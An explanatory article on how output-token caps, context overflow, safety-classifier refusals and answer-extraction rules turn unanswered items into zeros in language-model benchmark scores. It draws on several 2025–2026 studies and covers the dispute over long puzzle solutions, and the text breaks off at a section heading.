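# Cut-off answers and safety refusals as sources of error in language model benchmark scores

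## How a benchmark run turns a response into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare language models. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of items the model got right. Developers, buyers and regulators read that figure as a measure of what the model can do, but a model can fail an item for reasons that have little to do with ability. Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and a response may reach its token limit before it gives an answer. A prompt may also be too long for the model, or a safety mechanism may block a harmless question because of its wording or subject. Most scoring code gives such an item a zero, as it does for a wrong answer.

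The harness is the software that sends a benchmark's items to a model, collects the responses and scores them. The UK AI Security Institute develops an open-source harness called Inspect with Meridian Labs. According to the institute's *Inspect* documentation, every evaluation consists of a dataset (the items and their correct answers), a solver (the code that obtains a response) and a scorer (the code that marks it).

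### From question to response

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Anna runs 100 metres in a stated time, and the model must choose her average speed from four options. The answer key lists B, 5 metres per second.

The harness first wraps the question in a prompt. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions that the model is taking an exam and should reply with a single letter, followed by the question, the four labelled options and the word "Answer:". Other evaluators require a fixed answer format so that software can find the letter. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, asked for a last line consisting of "ANSWER:" and the letter.

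This prompt has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can hold at once, including both prompt and response. Anna's question uses little of it. A question about a long contract may not fit at all, and an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, adds each step to its history until the window is full. Both failures are called context overflow. The developer sets the window's size when building the model, and an evaluator ordinarily cannot enlarge it. A company that hosts the model can offer a smaller window, though, and *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed AI institutes, warns that commercial providers may differ in the context length they offer for the same model.

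Next the model writes its response, and many models produce reasoning that the user does not see before the visible answer. A second limit applies here, the output cap, which is the maximum number of tokens the evaluator or provider allows in one response. It usually covers the hidden reasoning too, so a model can use all the allowed tokens on reasoning and return no visible text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stresses that the cap is a harness setting and not a property of the model. The cap is one number in the request, which Lyu set at 2,048 tokens; another evaluator could allow the same model ten times as many for the same questions.

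Truncation is the end of a response at the output cap, before the model has finished, and the truncation rate is the share of responses in a run that ended this way. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) puts the definition formally. Let L be the number of tokens that the model would write for a question if nothing stopped it, and b the cap. The truncation rate is then

ρ(b) = Pr(L > b),

the probability that the natural length exceeds the cap. It depends on the questions and the model as well as on b, which is why a cap that is generous for Anna's speed may be far too small for a competition problem.

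A response can also be complete but contain no answer because it is a refusal. Sometimes the model itself writes that it cannot help. In other cases a safety classifier, a separate automated system that screens prompts or outputs, blocks the exchange. The classifier may act before the model has written anything or after it has written most of its response. Of the 305 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues examined on one set of medical exam questions, 266 contained no text and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the classifier had blocked. Some providers offer a fallback that sends the blocked request to another model, so the harness receives an answer that did not come from the model under test.

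Each reply carries a stop reason, a field that records why it ended. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* lists separate values for a response that finished naturally, one that reached the token limit set in the request, one that filled the model's context window, and a refusal. Labels vary between companies. Google Cloud has one for the token limit and several for blocked text, including SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST. If the connection drops or the server fails, the run gets an error instead of a reply, so there is no stop reason.

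### From response to score

The harness then runs an answer extractor, the code that finds the answer letter in the model's response. *FormationEval* first strips out any exposed reasoning, then searches for phrases such as "The answer is B". *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, began with a strict rule that accepted only a letter between two answer tags. After looking at how models responded, its researchers added looser rules, which the software tries in order: a letter with other text inside the tags, a bare letter, a leading letter followed by punctuation, and an explicit phrase. A response that matches none of these rules scores zero, as does an empty one.

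An extractor can miss an answer that a human reader would find. In Lyu's example, one model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while a further-trained version of it put the letter in a typesetting box, `\boxed{B}`. Both were right, but an extractor that looks only for the box marks the first model wrong. On 500 such questions, the extra training appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points with that extractor, but by only 9.8 points on the same responses with one that could read either form. Verma applied three extraction rules to 1,319 saved responses to school mathematics problems and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The lowest came from a loose rule that sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

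If the extractor misses an answer in a response, a better extractor can recover it from the log without running the model again, which isn't possible if the response was cut off before the answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model as the extractor, instructed to report the option the response settles on rather than solve the question. It has separate labels for responses with no clear answer and responses with several conflicting answers.

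Some harnesses avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D, so there is no written response to truncate. The score can be wrong, however, if the harness doesn't read the probabilities at the place where the model would put its letter. On 1,000 exam questions, Verma recorded scores of 21.10% for a mismatched set-up and between 75.20% and 77.20% for three sound ones. Most published results still use written responses. Lyu found 17 relevant multiple-choice results in 18 recent model releases, and 13 of them came from generated text.

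The scorer compares the extracted letter with the key, records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and averages these values over the items. A simple scorer has only these two values, so it records 0 when there is no letter to compare. For example, if the sample scorer in the *Inspect* documentation finds no answer in the response, it returns "incorrect" with the note "No answer."

Even a harness that logs missing answers separately from wrong ones can give both the same value in the average. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, has a special mark for "no answer", but its *Custom Scorers* page gives the mark's default numerical value as 0.0, the same as for an incorrect answer. Its *Standard Scorers* page states that an empty response also contributes 0.0. A refusal from a safety classifier arrives as a normal reply and is then scored. It typically receives a zero that Inspect's *Fallbacks*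 page describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

Benchmark software varies most in how it handles lost connections. If a short script catches the error and stores an empty string, the item scores zero. Inspect treats a lost connection as an error and halts the run by default. If the evaluator lets the run continue, the item is left out of the average, unless another setting tells the harness to score whatever the model had produced before the failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one item on which the grading software gave no verdict. Accuracy is 1/2, because the last two items are left out. If the error occurred while the model was working and the harness scores the partial result as wrong, accuracy is 1/3.

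Lyu's extractor gives a zero rather than drop an item, because an extractor that could skip items might raise accuracy by skipping the hard ones. A zero can therefore mean either that the model answered wrongly or that its answer was invalid. An invalid answer does not show whether the model could solve the item, because the response was cut off, overflowed, refused or lost. A truncated answer is not always invalid, since a model may state its choice early and reach the cap while checking it. *GlyphBench* (2026) accordingly counts a truncated response as correct if the extractor can find the right answer in it.

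### An invented run of 100 items

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions with a modest limit on output length and a safety classifier switched on. The extractor works perfectly, no connection fails, and none of the truncated responses contains an answer.

| Outcome | Items | Stop reason | Text that reaches the extractor | Score per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70 | finished | the right letter | 1 |
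| Wrong answer | 10 | finished | a wrong letter | 0 |
| Cut off | 12 | limit reached | unfinished reasoning, or nothing | 0 |
| Refused | 8 | refused (or finished, if the model wrote the refusal) | a polite refusal, or nothing | 0 |

Dividing the 70 correct answers by all 100 items gives an all-items accuracy of 70%, which counts invalid answers as wrong. Dividing them by the 80 items that received a valid answer gives an answered-only accuracy of 87.5%. Coverage is the share of items with a valid answer, here 80%. Multiplying answered-only accuracy by coverage gives all-items accuracy (0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70). *QVAC Genesis III* reports a measure like coverage, called Valid Answer Rate, alongside its accuracies.

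The choice between all-items and answered-only accuracy can reverse a ranking. A second model that answers all 100 questions and gets 78 right is 8 points ahead of the first by all-items accuracy and 9.5 points behind by answered-only accuracy. The first model would have scored about 87.5% with a higher output limit and no filter only if the 20 missing items were about as easy for it as the other 80, which is doubtful because long responses tend to go with hard questions. Evaluators can bound how much the missing items would change the score, but they need the counts in the table, which a bare "70%" does not include.

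### Capability and delivered performance

A benchmark score can measure either capability or delivered performance. Capability is what the model can do when it has enough tokens to finish and nothing blocks its response. Delivered performance is what a user of the product receives under that product's limits and filters.

Suppose one of the eight refusals was to a harmless question about how a virus enters a cell. A researcher who wants to know whether the model understands virology should treat the zero as an artefact, because the filter prevented the question from testing the model's knowledge. A university considering buying the product for its biology students should treat the zero as a real result, since the students would meet the same filter. Okonkwo and colleagues make this distinction in their medical tests and conclude that Claude Fable 5 was limited mainly by its willingness to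 engage, not by its capability once it did.

Truncated responses need more careful interpretation because the evaluator often chose the token limit. A zero for a response cut off at 2,048 tokens reflects the performance users get only if the product has the same limit. If users get 30,000 tokens, the zero measures neither what the model can do nor what users receive. Similarly, a zero caused by a dropped connection matters to a buyer only to the extent that users lose their connections at a similar rate.

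*Ask, Relax, or Act* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences, had 185 truncated responses among 8,640. Its researchers kept them in the denominator as "unsuccessful deliveries" but did not call them reasoning errors. Accuracy was 83.46% over all tasks and 85.29% over the completed ones. The difference can be larger. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 added binary numbers of various lengths, and between 3% and 25% of its responses ran out of tokens, depending on how the researchers wrote the numbers. They counted these responses as incorrect. Truncation was most common at intermediate lengths, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew. Leaving out the truncated responses would have raised accuracy at some lengths by as much as 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but would not have changed the overall grade for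 the task.

Whether a formatting failure should count as a wrong answer depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested a small model, Gemma-3-4B-It, using the same instruction in Korean and English to put its answers in a box. Extraction failed for 97.99% of the Korean responses and 13.33% of the English ones. The researchers deliberately scored these failures as wrong, reasoning that following an instruction in Korean is part of being able to work in Korean. That rule is fair for a product that passes answers on to other software, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of what the model knows.

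Evaluators need to decide the purpose of an evaluation before they choose its protocol, as the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. An evaluator measuring the upper bound of a model's capability may rewrite prompts between runs to reduce refusals. In a test of typical use, that rewriting would remove part of what users experience. The guide also recommends that evaluators record whether the model's safeguards were on or off and justify the choice by the aim of the evaluation.

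## Output limits that stop a response before its answer

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, so its response can reach the output cap and stop before the answer begins. *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's book on training such models, describes this problem and notes that evaluators often copy a cap that was ample for models that answer directly.

Because the answer comes last, an output limit takes away either all of the credit for a problem or none of it. Suppose a model needs 1,400 tokens of reasoning and 50 tokens of answer to solve a problem. It gets full marks with a limit of 1,450 tokens and zero with a limit of 1,400, just as it would with a limit of 8.

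### How reasoning fills the cap

Some software sets the split between reasoning and answer for the evaluator. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, calculates a reasoning allowance for models that need one. According to *Reasoning*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect documentation, OpenRouter multiplies the output cap by a ratio that depends on the requested effort: 0.5 at medium, 0.8 at high and 0.95 at the top setting. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, high effort leaves 2,000 tokens for the answer and the top setting leaves 500. An answer of 500 tokens is plenty for a multiple-choice letter but may be too short for a computer program. The allowance also has a minimum of 1,024 tokens, so an older-style cap of 1,000 leaves no room for an answer.

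The prompt can also affect whether a response is cut off, though it does not count towards the cap. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 42 of 234 responses used their whole allowance of 1,536 tokens on reasoning and contained no text. In an earlier set of runs with the same cap, the share was between 36% and 50%, depending on the material in the prompt. The researchers think a long or noisy prompt takes up the context window and also leads the model to reason for longer, which uses up the cap. They repeated the main runs with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and they consider anything under 2,000 unsafe for a reasoning model with such a prompt.

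A model whose typical response is short can still often reach the output limit before answering. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, limited each reply to 5,000 tokens, including reasoning. Of the 407 replies with no visible text, 363 had reached the limit, and 351 of those came from one model, Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Among GLM 5.3 replies that involved reasoning, the median reasoning length was only 187 tokens, so checking the median would not have revealed the problem.

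Current models can exhaust far larger limits. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests whether models can work out why an AI agent failed, allowed 64,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. At its top effort setting, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 93,000 reasoning tokens on one diagnosis and no answer within the limit, so the researchers ran Anthropic's models at a lower setting. Four models from other companies still returned a total of 14 invalid answers. In each case, the reasoning had reached the token limit, and the item scored zero.

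### One model at seven caps

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports Verma's test of the output cap using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Verma changed only the cap and kept the prompts, the extraction rule and the decoding method (taking the most probable next token at each step) fixed.

| Output cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
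|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The cap accounts for the entire 93.1-point difference between the first row and the last. Almost all of the increase occurs between 128 and 512 tokens, because nearly all of this model's solutions need more than 128 tokens and only 3% need more than 512. A cap of 128 tokens lowers the score almost as much as a cap of 8, even though it seems more reasonable.

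With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the responses finished, but 51.55% were scored as correct. At least one response in ten was therefore cut off but still contained the right answer where the extractor could find it.

In a separate run, Verma switched on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes a block of reasoning before the answer, and kept the cap at 256 tokens. Every response hit the cap, averaging 256 tokens of reasoning and zero of answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the extractor picked up numbers from the unfinished reasoning. This was 43 points lower than in the 256-token run without thinking, but Verma warns against attributing the gap to reasoning, since only the run without thinking left room for an answer.

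### Calibrating the cap

Verma recommends choosing the cap by experiment, on questions that do not count towards the final score. The evaluator runs the model on this calibration set, records accuracy and the truncation rate, and repeats with a higher cap until truncation is near zero and accuracy is within a preset margin of its plateau. In the sweep above, moving from 512 to 1,024 tokens added 1.14 points, so an evaluator with a two-point margin could have settled for 512, but one with a one-point margin could not. Verma also asks evaluators to publish the cap, the spread of response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap and the conditions that ended a response.

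There is no agreed threshold for a "near zero" truncation rate. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, calls a rerun adequate if no more than 1% of responses hit the cap. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) required only 90% of responses to finish. Its researchers tried a cap of 2,048 tokens on 300 development questions and found that no combination of model and benchmark met this requirement, but they used that cap everywhere anyway. On one benchmark, models trained with their method hit the cap on 25.7% of responses, compared with 12.5% for models trained with the method they were testing it against. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison reflects truncation rates as well as answer quality.

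An output limit that is large enough for one benchmark may be too small for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, every model reached the limit in fewer than 1% of its responses. On AIME, a harder American school competition, the four reasoning models reached it in 7% to 11% of theirs.

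An evaluator also cannot work out what cap to set from the length of the answer. In GPT-5's binary addition test, the cap was at least 4,096 tokens and several times the length of a correct sum, with more added for reasoning. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* found that with reasoning off, truncation occurred only on long answers, at sizes where accuracy was already close to zero. Long answers alone can exceed a cap, as in the dispute over Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but in the addition test responses were cut off mainly because reasoning used up the available tokens.

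Raising the output limit helps only when truncation causes the invalid responses. In *Hob-VL* (2026), a test of logical reasoning about images, a GLM model with thinking switched on gave 827 invalid responses, and 826 of them had stopped at the limit. A DeepSeek model gave 639 invalid responses in the same test, but only 81 had reached the limit. The rest were complete but did not give the answer in the required form, so a higher limit would not have helped.

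### Cut-off reasoning against no reasoning

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Chains* that three of four models did worse with incomplete reasoning than with none. They first measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then repeated the test with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. The models reasoned step by step in one condition, had to answer directly in another, and reasoned in code, in comments or in both in three more.

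With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of AIME problems when it answered directly and 17% when it reasoned. With 30% of its usual tokens, the figures were 47% and 7%. At the tightest limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with it. Grok 4.1 was the exception, still solving 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens. Su and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

They conclude that incomplete reasoning actively misleads a model, but their design can't establish that. They measured the share of problems with a correct final answer, so a response that ended before giving an answer counted the same as one with a wrong answer, and they report no truncation rates. A model that needs 10,000 tokens and gets 5,000 will usually score zero even if every step up to the cutoff was sound. To find out whether the partial reasoning did harm, they would have to make the model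 answer from it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* does something similar. When reasoning reaches the cap, the software adds the marker that introduces an answer and takes the answer from what the model writes next.

The comparison also calls for caution because the direct and reasoned answers had different token limits. Su and colleagues set each limit as a percentage of the tokens that condition had used on its own. The test also appears to be small. The published AIME percentages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 problems per figure, so 53% against 17% would be 16 problems against 5. The result is still useful to evaluators because it shows that a model capped well below its usual length can score lower with reasoning on than with reasoning off, and that the size of the drop varies greatly from model to model.

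Some researchers deal with cut-off answers by switching reasoning off. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who deserved the credit for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, sending each model 6,900 requests. With reasoning on, Z.ai's glm-5.1 completed only about 23% of its answers and minimax-m2.7 about 80%. Both models often used their whole output on reasoning. When the researchers reran both models with reasoning off, they completed about 95% and 99% of their answers, respectively.

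Turning reasoning off was a reasonable fix for a study of which inventors the models name. In a test of ability, it would replace the model under test with a non-reasoning version, which is usually weaker on hard problems. Evaluators also can no longer do this with every model. The UK AI Security Institute lists several that reason whatever the evaluator requests, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

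### Would the truncated answers have been wrong anyway?

If long responses are mostly wrong, then many of the responses that a cap cuts off would have scored zero without it. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks with a cap of 32,000 tokens and compared the lengths of right and wrong responses for some of them. The wrong responses were typically longer, across model sizes and developers. A large proportion of the wrong responses from GLM-4.5 Air and MiroThinker 1.5 30B were very long.

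Most of the models rarely reached the cap. MiroThinker reached it on 13% of its responses, DASD 30B-A3B on 8%, and five others on between 1% and 3%. The scores of MiroThinker and DASD 30B-A3B therefore depend considerably on whether the missing answers would have been right.

Within a single effort setting, wrong responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss models were longer than right ones, but raising the setting from medium to high made the models write more and score higher on almost every benchmark. Warner and colleagues infer that hard questions produce both the long reasoning and the errors, so the length data do not mean that long reasoning causes errors. If they are right, truncated items are harder on average than completed ones, and it would be too generous to assume that the model would have done equally well on both. The same caution applies to GPT-5's higher accuracy at binary addition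 when the truncated sums are left out.

It is hard to tell from a single run how much too generous this is. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared truncated and completed attempts by one reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and found that the truncated attempts had pass rates 8 to 45 points lower in all four test categories. But an attempt that stops before the answer will normally fail however well it was going, so the gap reflects both the difficulty of the items and the effect of the output limit. Separating the two requires a second run with a higher limit.

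Several groups have done such reruns, with very different results that depend largely on how the first token limit compared with the model's usual response length. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) reports the largest recovery, from two small Qwen3.5 models run in thinking mode on the 30 AIME problems of 2026. With 16,384 tokens, between 84% and 90% of responses hit the limit, and the models averaged 10.5% and 16.2% correct. With about 65,000 tokens, between 9% and 18% hit the limit, and the averages rose to 75.4% and 84.5%. The first limit had been cutting off responses of ordinary length, and the great majority of those that could finish under the higher limit were correct.

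When a cap stops only the longest responses, raising it adds fewer correct answers per response allowed to finish. In Verma's sweep, raising the cap from 256 to 512 tokens added about seven correct answers for every ten responses it allowed to finish, while raising it from 512 to 1,024 added about four, even though the model was answering more than nine in ten questions correctly overall.

In some reruns, raising the output limit did not improve results. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scored the same responses at 40 tokens and at 256. For one model on one test, 248 of 348 responses hit the lower limit and 60 hit the higher one, but the number of correct responses was 84 at both limits. The responses that finished only under the higher limit failed on content or format. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested a Gemini model on map navigation and counted how often its first reply contained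 a legal move. It did so in 53 of 128 replies with a limit of 2,048 tokens and in 46 of 128 with a limit of 8,192, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested whether a low cap changes which problems count as hard for a model. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%. The overlap between the two sets of hard problems, measured as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.90. Two runs at the same cap had an overlap of 0.88, so raising the cap changed the set no more than repeating the test did.

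In other reruns, many responses were still unfinished. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models tasks with more and more items until they failed, and 16 reasoning configurations ran out of tokens before they gave wrong answers. With four times the cap, six failed by giving wrong answers, eight ran out again and two reached the end of the test. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search across mathematics problems and agent records, successive increases in the cap reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The researchers took this as a sign that truncation follows problem difficulty at least as much as the size of the cap.

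*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 100 hard programming problems, with five attempts at each. Of the 500 attempts, 150 hit the 128,000-token cap, but only 35 contained no program. The model had usually reached a solution and then kept checking it until the tokens ran out. Letting the attempts continue to 250,000 tokens reduced the cap hits to 124 and raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.0%. Eight of those 124 attempts had become unstable rather than continuing to reason, and one wrote the same phrase 7,743 times.

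*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found the same thing at a smaller scale. Of 45,000 responses, 31 reached a cap of 65,536 tokens, and in 25 of these the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition. A response stuck in a loop won't reach an answer under any practical cap, so scoring it zero seems fair.

An evaluator can find out which case applies by rerunning only the truncated items. *Ask, Relax, or Act* raised its limit in steps from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens and kept the responses that were already complete. In the final round of 577 retries, 515 finished. If the model's output varies from run to run, though, a retry gives the truncated items another attempt that the other items did not get.

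Even if the models would have failed many of the truncated items anyway, uneven truncation can still distort a comparison. Taşaltı and colleagues gave their models the same 30 AIME problems in English and Turkish and counted the problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. With thinking off, the models solved 91.7% in English and 88.3% in Turkish. With thinking on and the same token cap, the truncation rate rose to 86.7% in English but only 39.9% in Turkish, and the scores fell to 40.0% and 85.0%. The problems were no harder in English, so the researchers attribute the language gap to the thinking mode and token budget rather than to a difference in ability.

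### When the judge runs out of tokens

When software can't check an answer against a key, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. A judge that reasons before its verdict has its own output cap, and if it reaches the cap while still reasoning, it gives no verdict. The model being tested can then lose a mark for a complete, correct response.

CoT-Pass@k, the metric that Taşaltı and colleagues audited, shows how this enters a score. It builds on Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate for that question is

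Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula but counts an attempt in c only if the answer is correct and a judge also approves the reasoning. The difference between the two metrics should therefore show how often a model reaches right answers by bad reasoning.

In the audit, each judge assessed every correct solution three times, normally with a limit of 16,384 tokens per judgment, and the solution counted if approvals outnumbered rejections. A judgment that ran out of tokens was neither an approval nor a rejection, so if all three ran out, the solution counted against the model even though none of them rejected it.

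One judge, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, hit its token limit on 33% to 54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5 solutions. Another, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, hit its limit on 18% at most, usually after it had written its verdict. On identical solutions in thinking mode, the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 5.7 points with the Gemma judge and 1.4 points with the Qwen judge. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted the Gemma judge's unfinished judgments as approvals, 92.7% of its gap disappeared. This is an upper bound on the limit's effect, because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection. Still, the token limit, rather than faulty reasoning in the solutions, could account for almost all of the 5.7-point gap.

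A truncated judgment is harder to notice when the software can still extract a result from it. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, one judge hit its cap on 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but the software still extracted results from them. The researchers discovered this only by checking the stop reasons, and they discarded the whole condition. Another judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, was still reasoning after 24,000 tokens on a single query and had returned nothing. A judge that did not reason first completed all 2,354 of its calls with less than 1% truncation. These results are a fair reason to try a judge that does not reason first before raising the cap.

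### The caps that evaluators use now

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model rankings, sets different output limits for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for Intelligence Index v5.0.1 limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens, or fewer if the model itself allows fewer. Reasoning models get the maximum their developers permit, so their limits vary by model.

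Vals AI, another company that runs benchmarks, lists an output cap for each model. Its *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens, which is also the most Alibaba allows. Its *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) lists 2,000,000, more than sixty times as many.

When a benchmark caps each model's output at the developer's maximum, a zero for a truncated response reflects the performance the model delivers. But comparing two models then also means comparing their developers' limits. A shared cap, such as the 64,000 tokens in *ReplayRCA*, gives every model equal room but disadvantages those that write long responses.

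The same output limit can also affect models differently because companies set different default levels of reasoning effort. According to the UK AI Security Institute, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 default to maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 to high and the GPT-6 models to medium. An evaluator who keeps these defaults and applies one limit to all of the models is more likely to cut off responses from GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

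Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmark tests, describes its prompts and temperature settings on its benchmarking page but doesn't state an output limit there. It publishes logs with token counts for most of the tests it runs itself, so a reader who suspects truncation can check the logs for responses that stop at the same length.

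## A disputed case: puzzles with very long solutions

In most benchmarks the answer is short, and the reasoning before it uses up the output cap. But when a puzzle's solution takes thousands of moves, the answer alone can exceed the cap. In 2025 this possibility became central to a public dispute over what reasoning models can do.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size. They called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that the models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics replied that some of the zero scores came from the token limit and others from puzzles that had no solution.

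### The Apple experiment

The experiment used four puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
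| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to the number of blocks | by 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per response, and they planned 25 responses at each puzzle size.

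The prompt required the complete list of moves in the final answer, and also whenever the model explored a possible solution in its reasoning. A simulator then replayed the final list. A response was correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. Under this rule, a list of 255 moves with one illegal move is marked wrong, as is a list that stops halfway.

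The researchers dropped responses that did not follow the requested format. They do not report how many they dropped or how many reached the cap. Their figure for DeepSeek-R1 at 8 disks is 18.2%, which is not a possible score out of 25 responses, so the number of responses per data point evidently varied.

They also found that the reasoning at first grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but became shorter near the size at which a model began to fail, even though most responses were well below the cap. The decline was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

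### A joke with some sound objections

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Lawsen later explained that the reply was a joke, and The Decoder reported that it contained many mistakes. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it an "error-ridden joke" and denied that it refuted anything, but some of its objections are correct.

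Models sometimes stop on purpose. Opus and Lawsen quote a response from another user's replication that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". Such a response ends normally, so a count of truncated responses would not include it, and the simulator would mark it as a failure because it doesn't reach the goal.

They also asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They report very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but they ran too few trials to give a firm figure.

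This result is good evidence that the models had learned the method, which Shojaee and colleagues do not dispute. They expect the standard solutions to be in the training data, and they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps. When a model writes a program, a computer carries out those steps, so a model could score high on programs and low on lists.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested models with a solving method in the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For Tower of Hanoi, the method was the standard recursive algorithm, which determines every move. For Checker Jumping, it was only a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

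### Puzzles with no solution

In River Crossing, the boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for larger groups. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Opus and Lawsen objected that the experiment included these unsolvable puzzles and scored the models as failing them. Even a response that correctly said the puzzle had no solution would have scored zero.

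The researchers may not have run the impossible version. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan made the same objection, but a reader then pointed out that the appendix seemed to use the three-seat boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Chan (2025) accepted that a four-seat boat would have made the larger puzzles solvable. The revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs.

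An unsolvable item is a flaw in the benchmark, so raising the output cap or rerunning the item cannot fix it. If 3 items in a 20-item benchmark have no solution, a perfect model scores 85%. Evaluators can avoid this by checking that every item has a solution, or by accepting "no solution" as an answer when it is correct.

Scores on the smaller groups are still low when the larger groups are excluded. Accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves, and the first illegal move typically came at about move four. A list of 11 boat trips needs a few hundred tokens at most.

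Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of River Crossing, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of crossings work. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. River Crossing scores therefore depend on how tightly the rules constrain the solution, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

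### How many disks fit in 64,000 tokens

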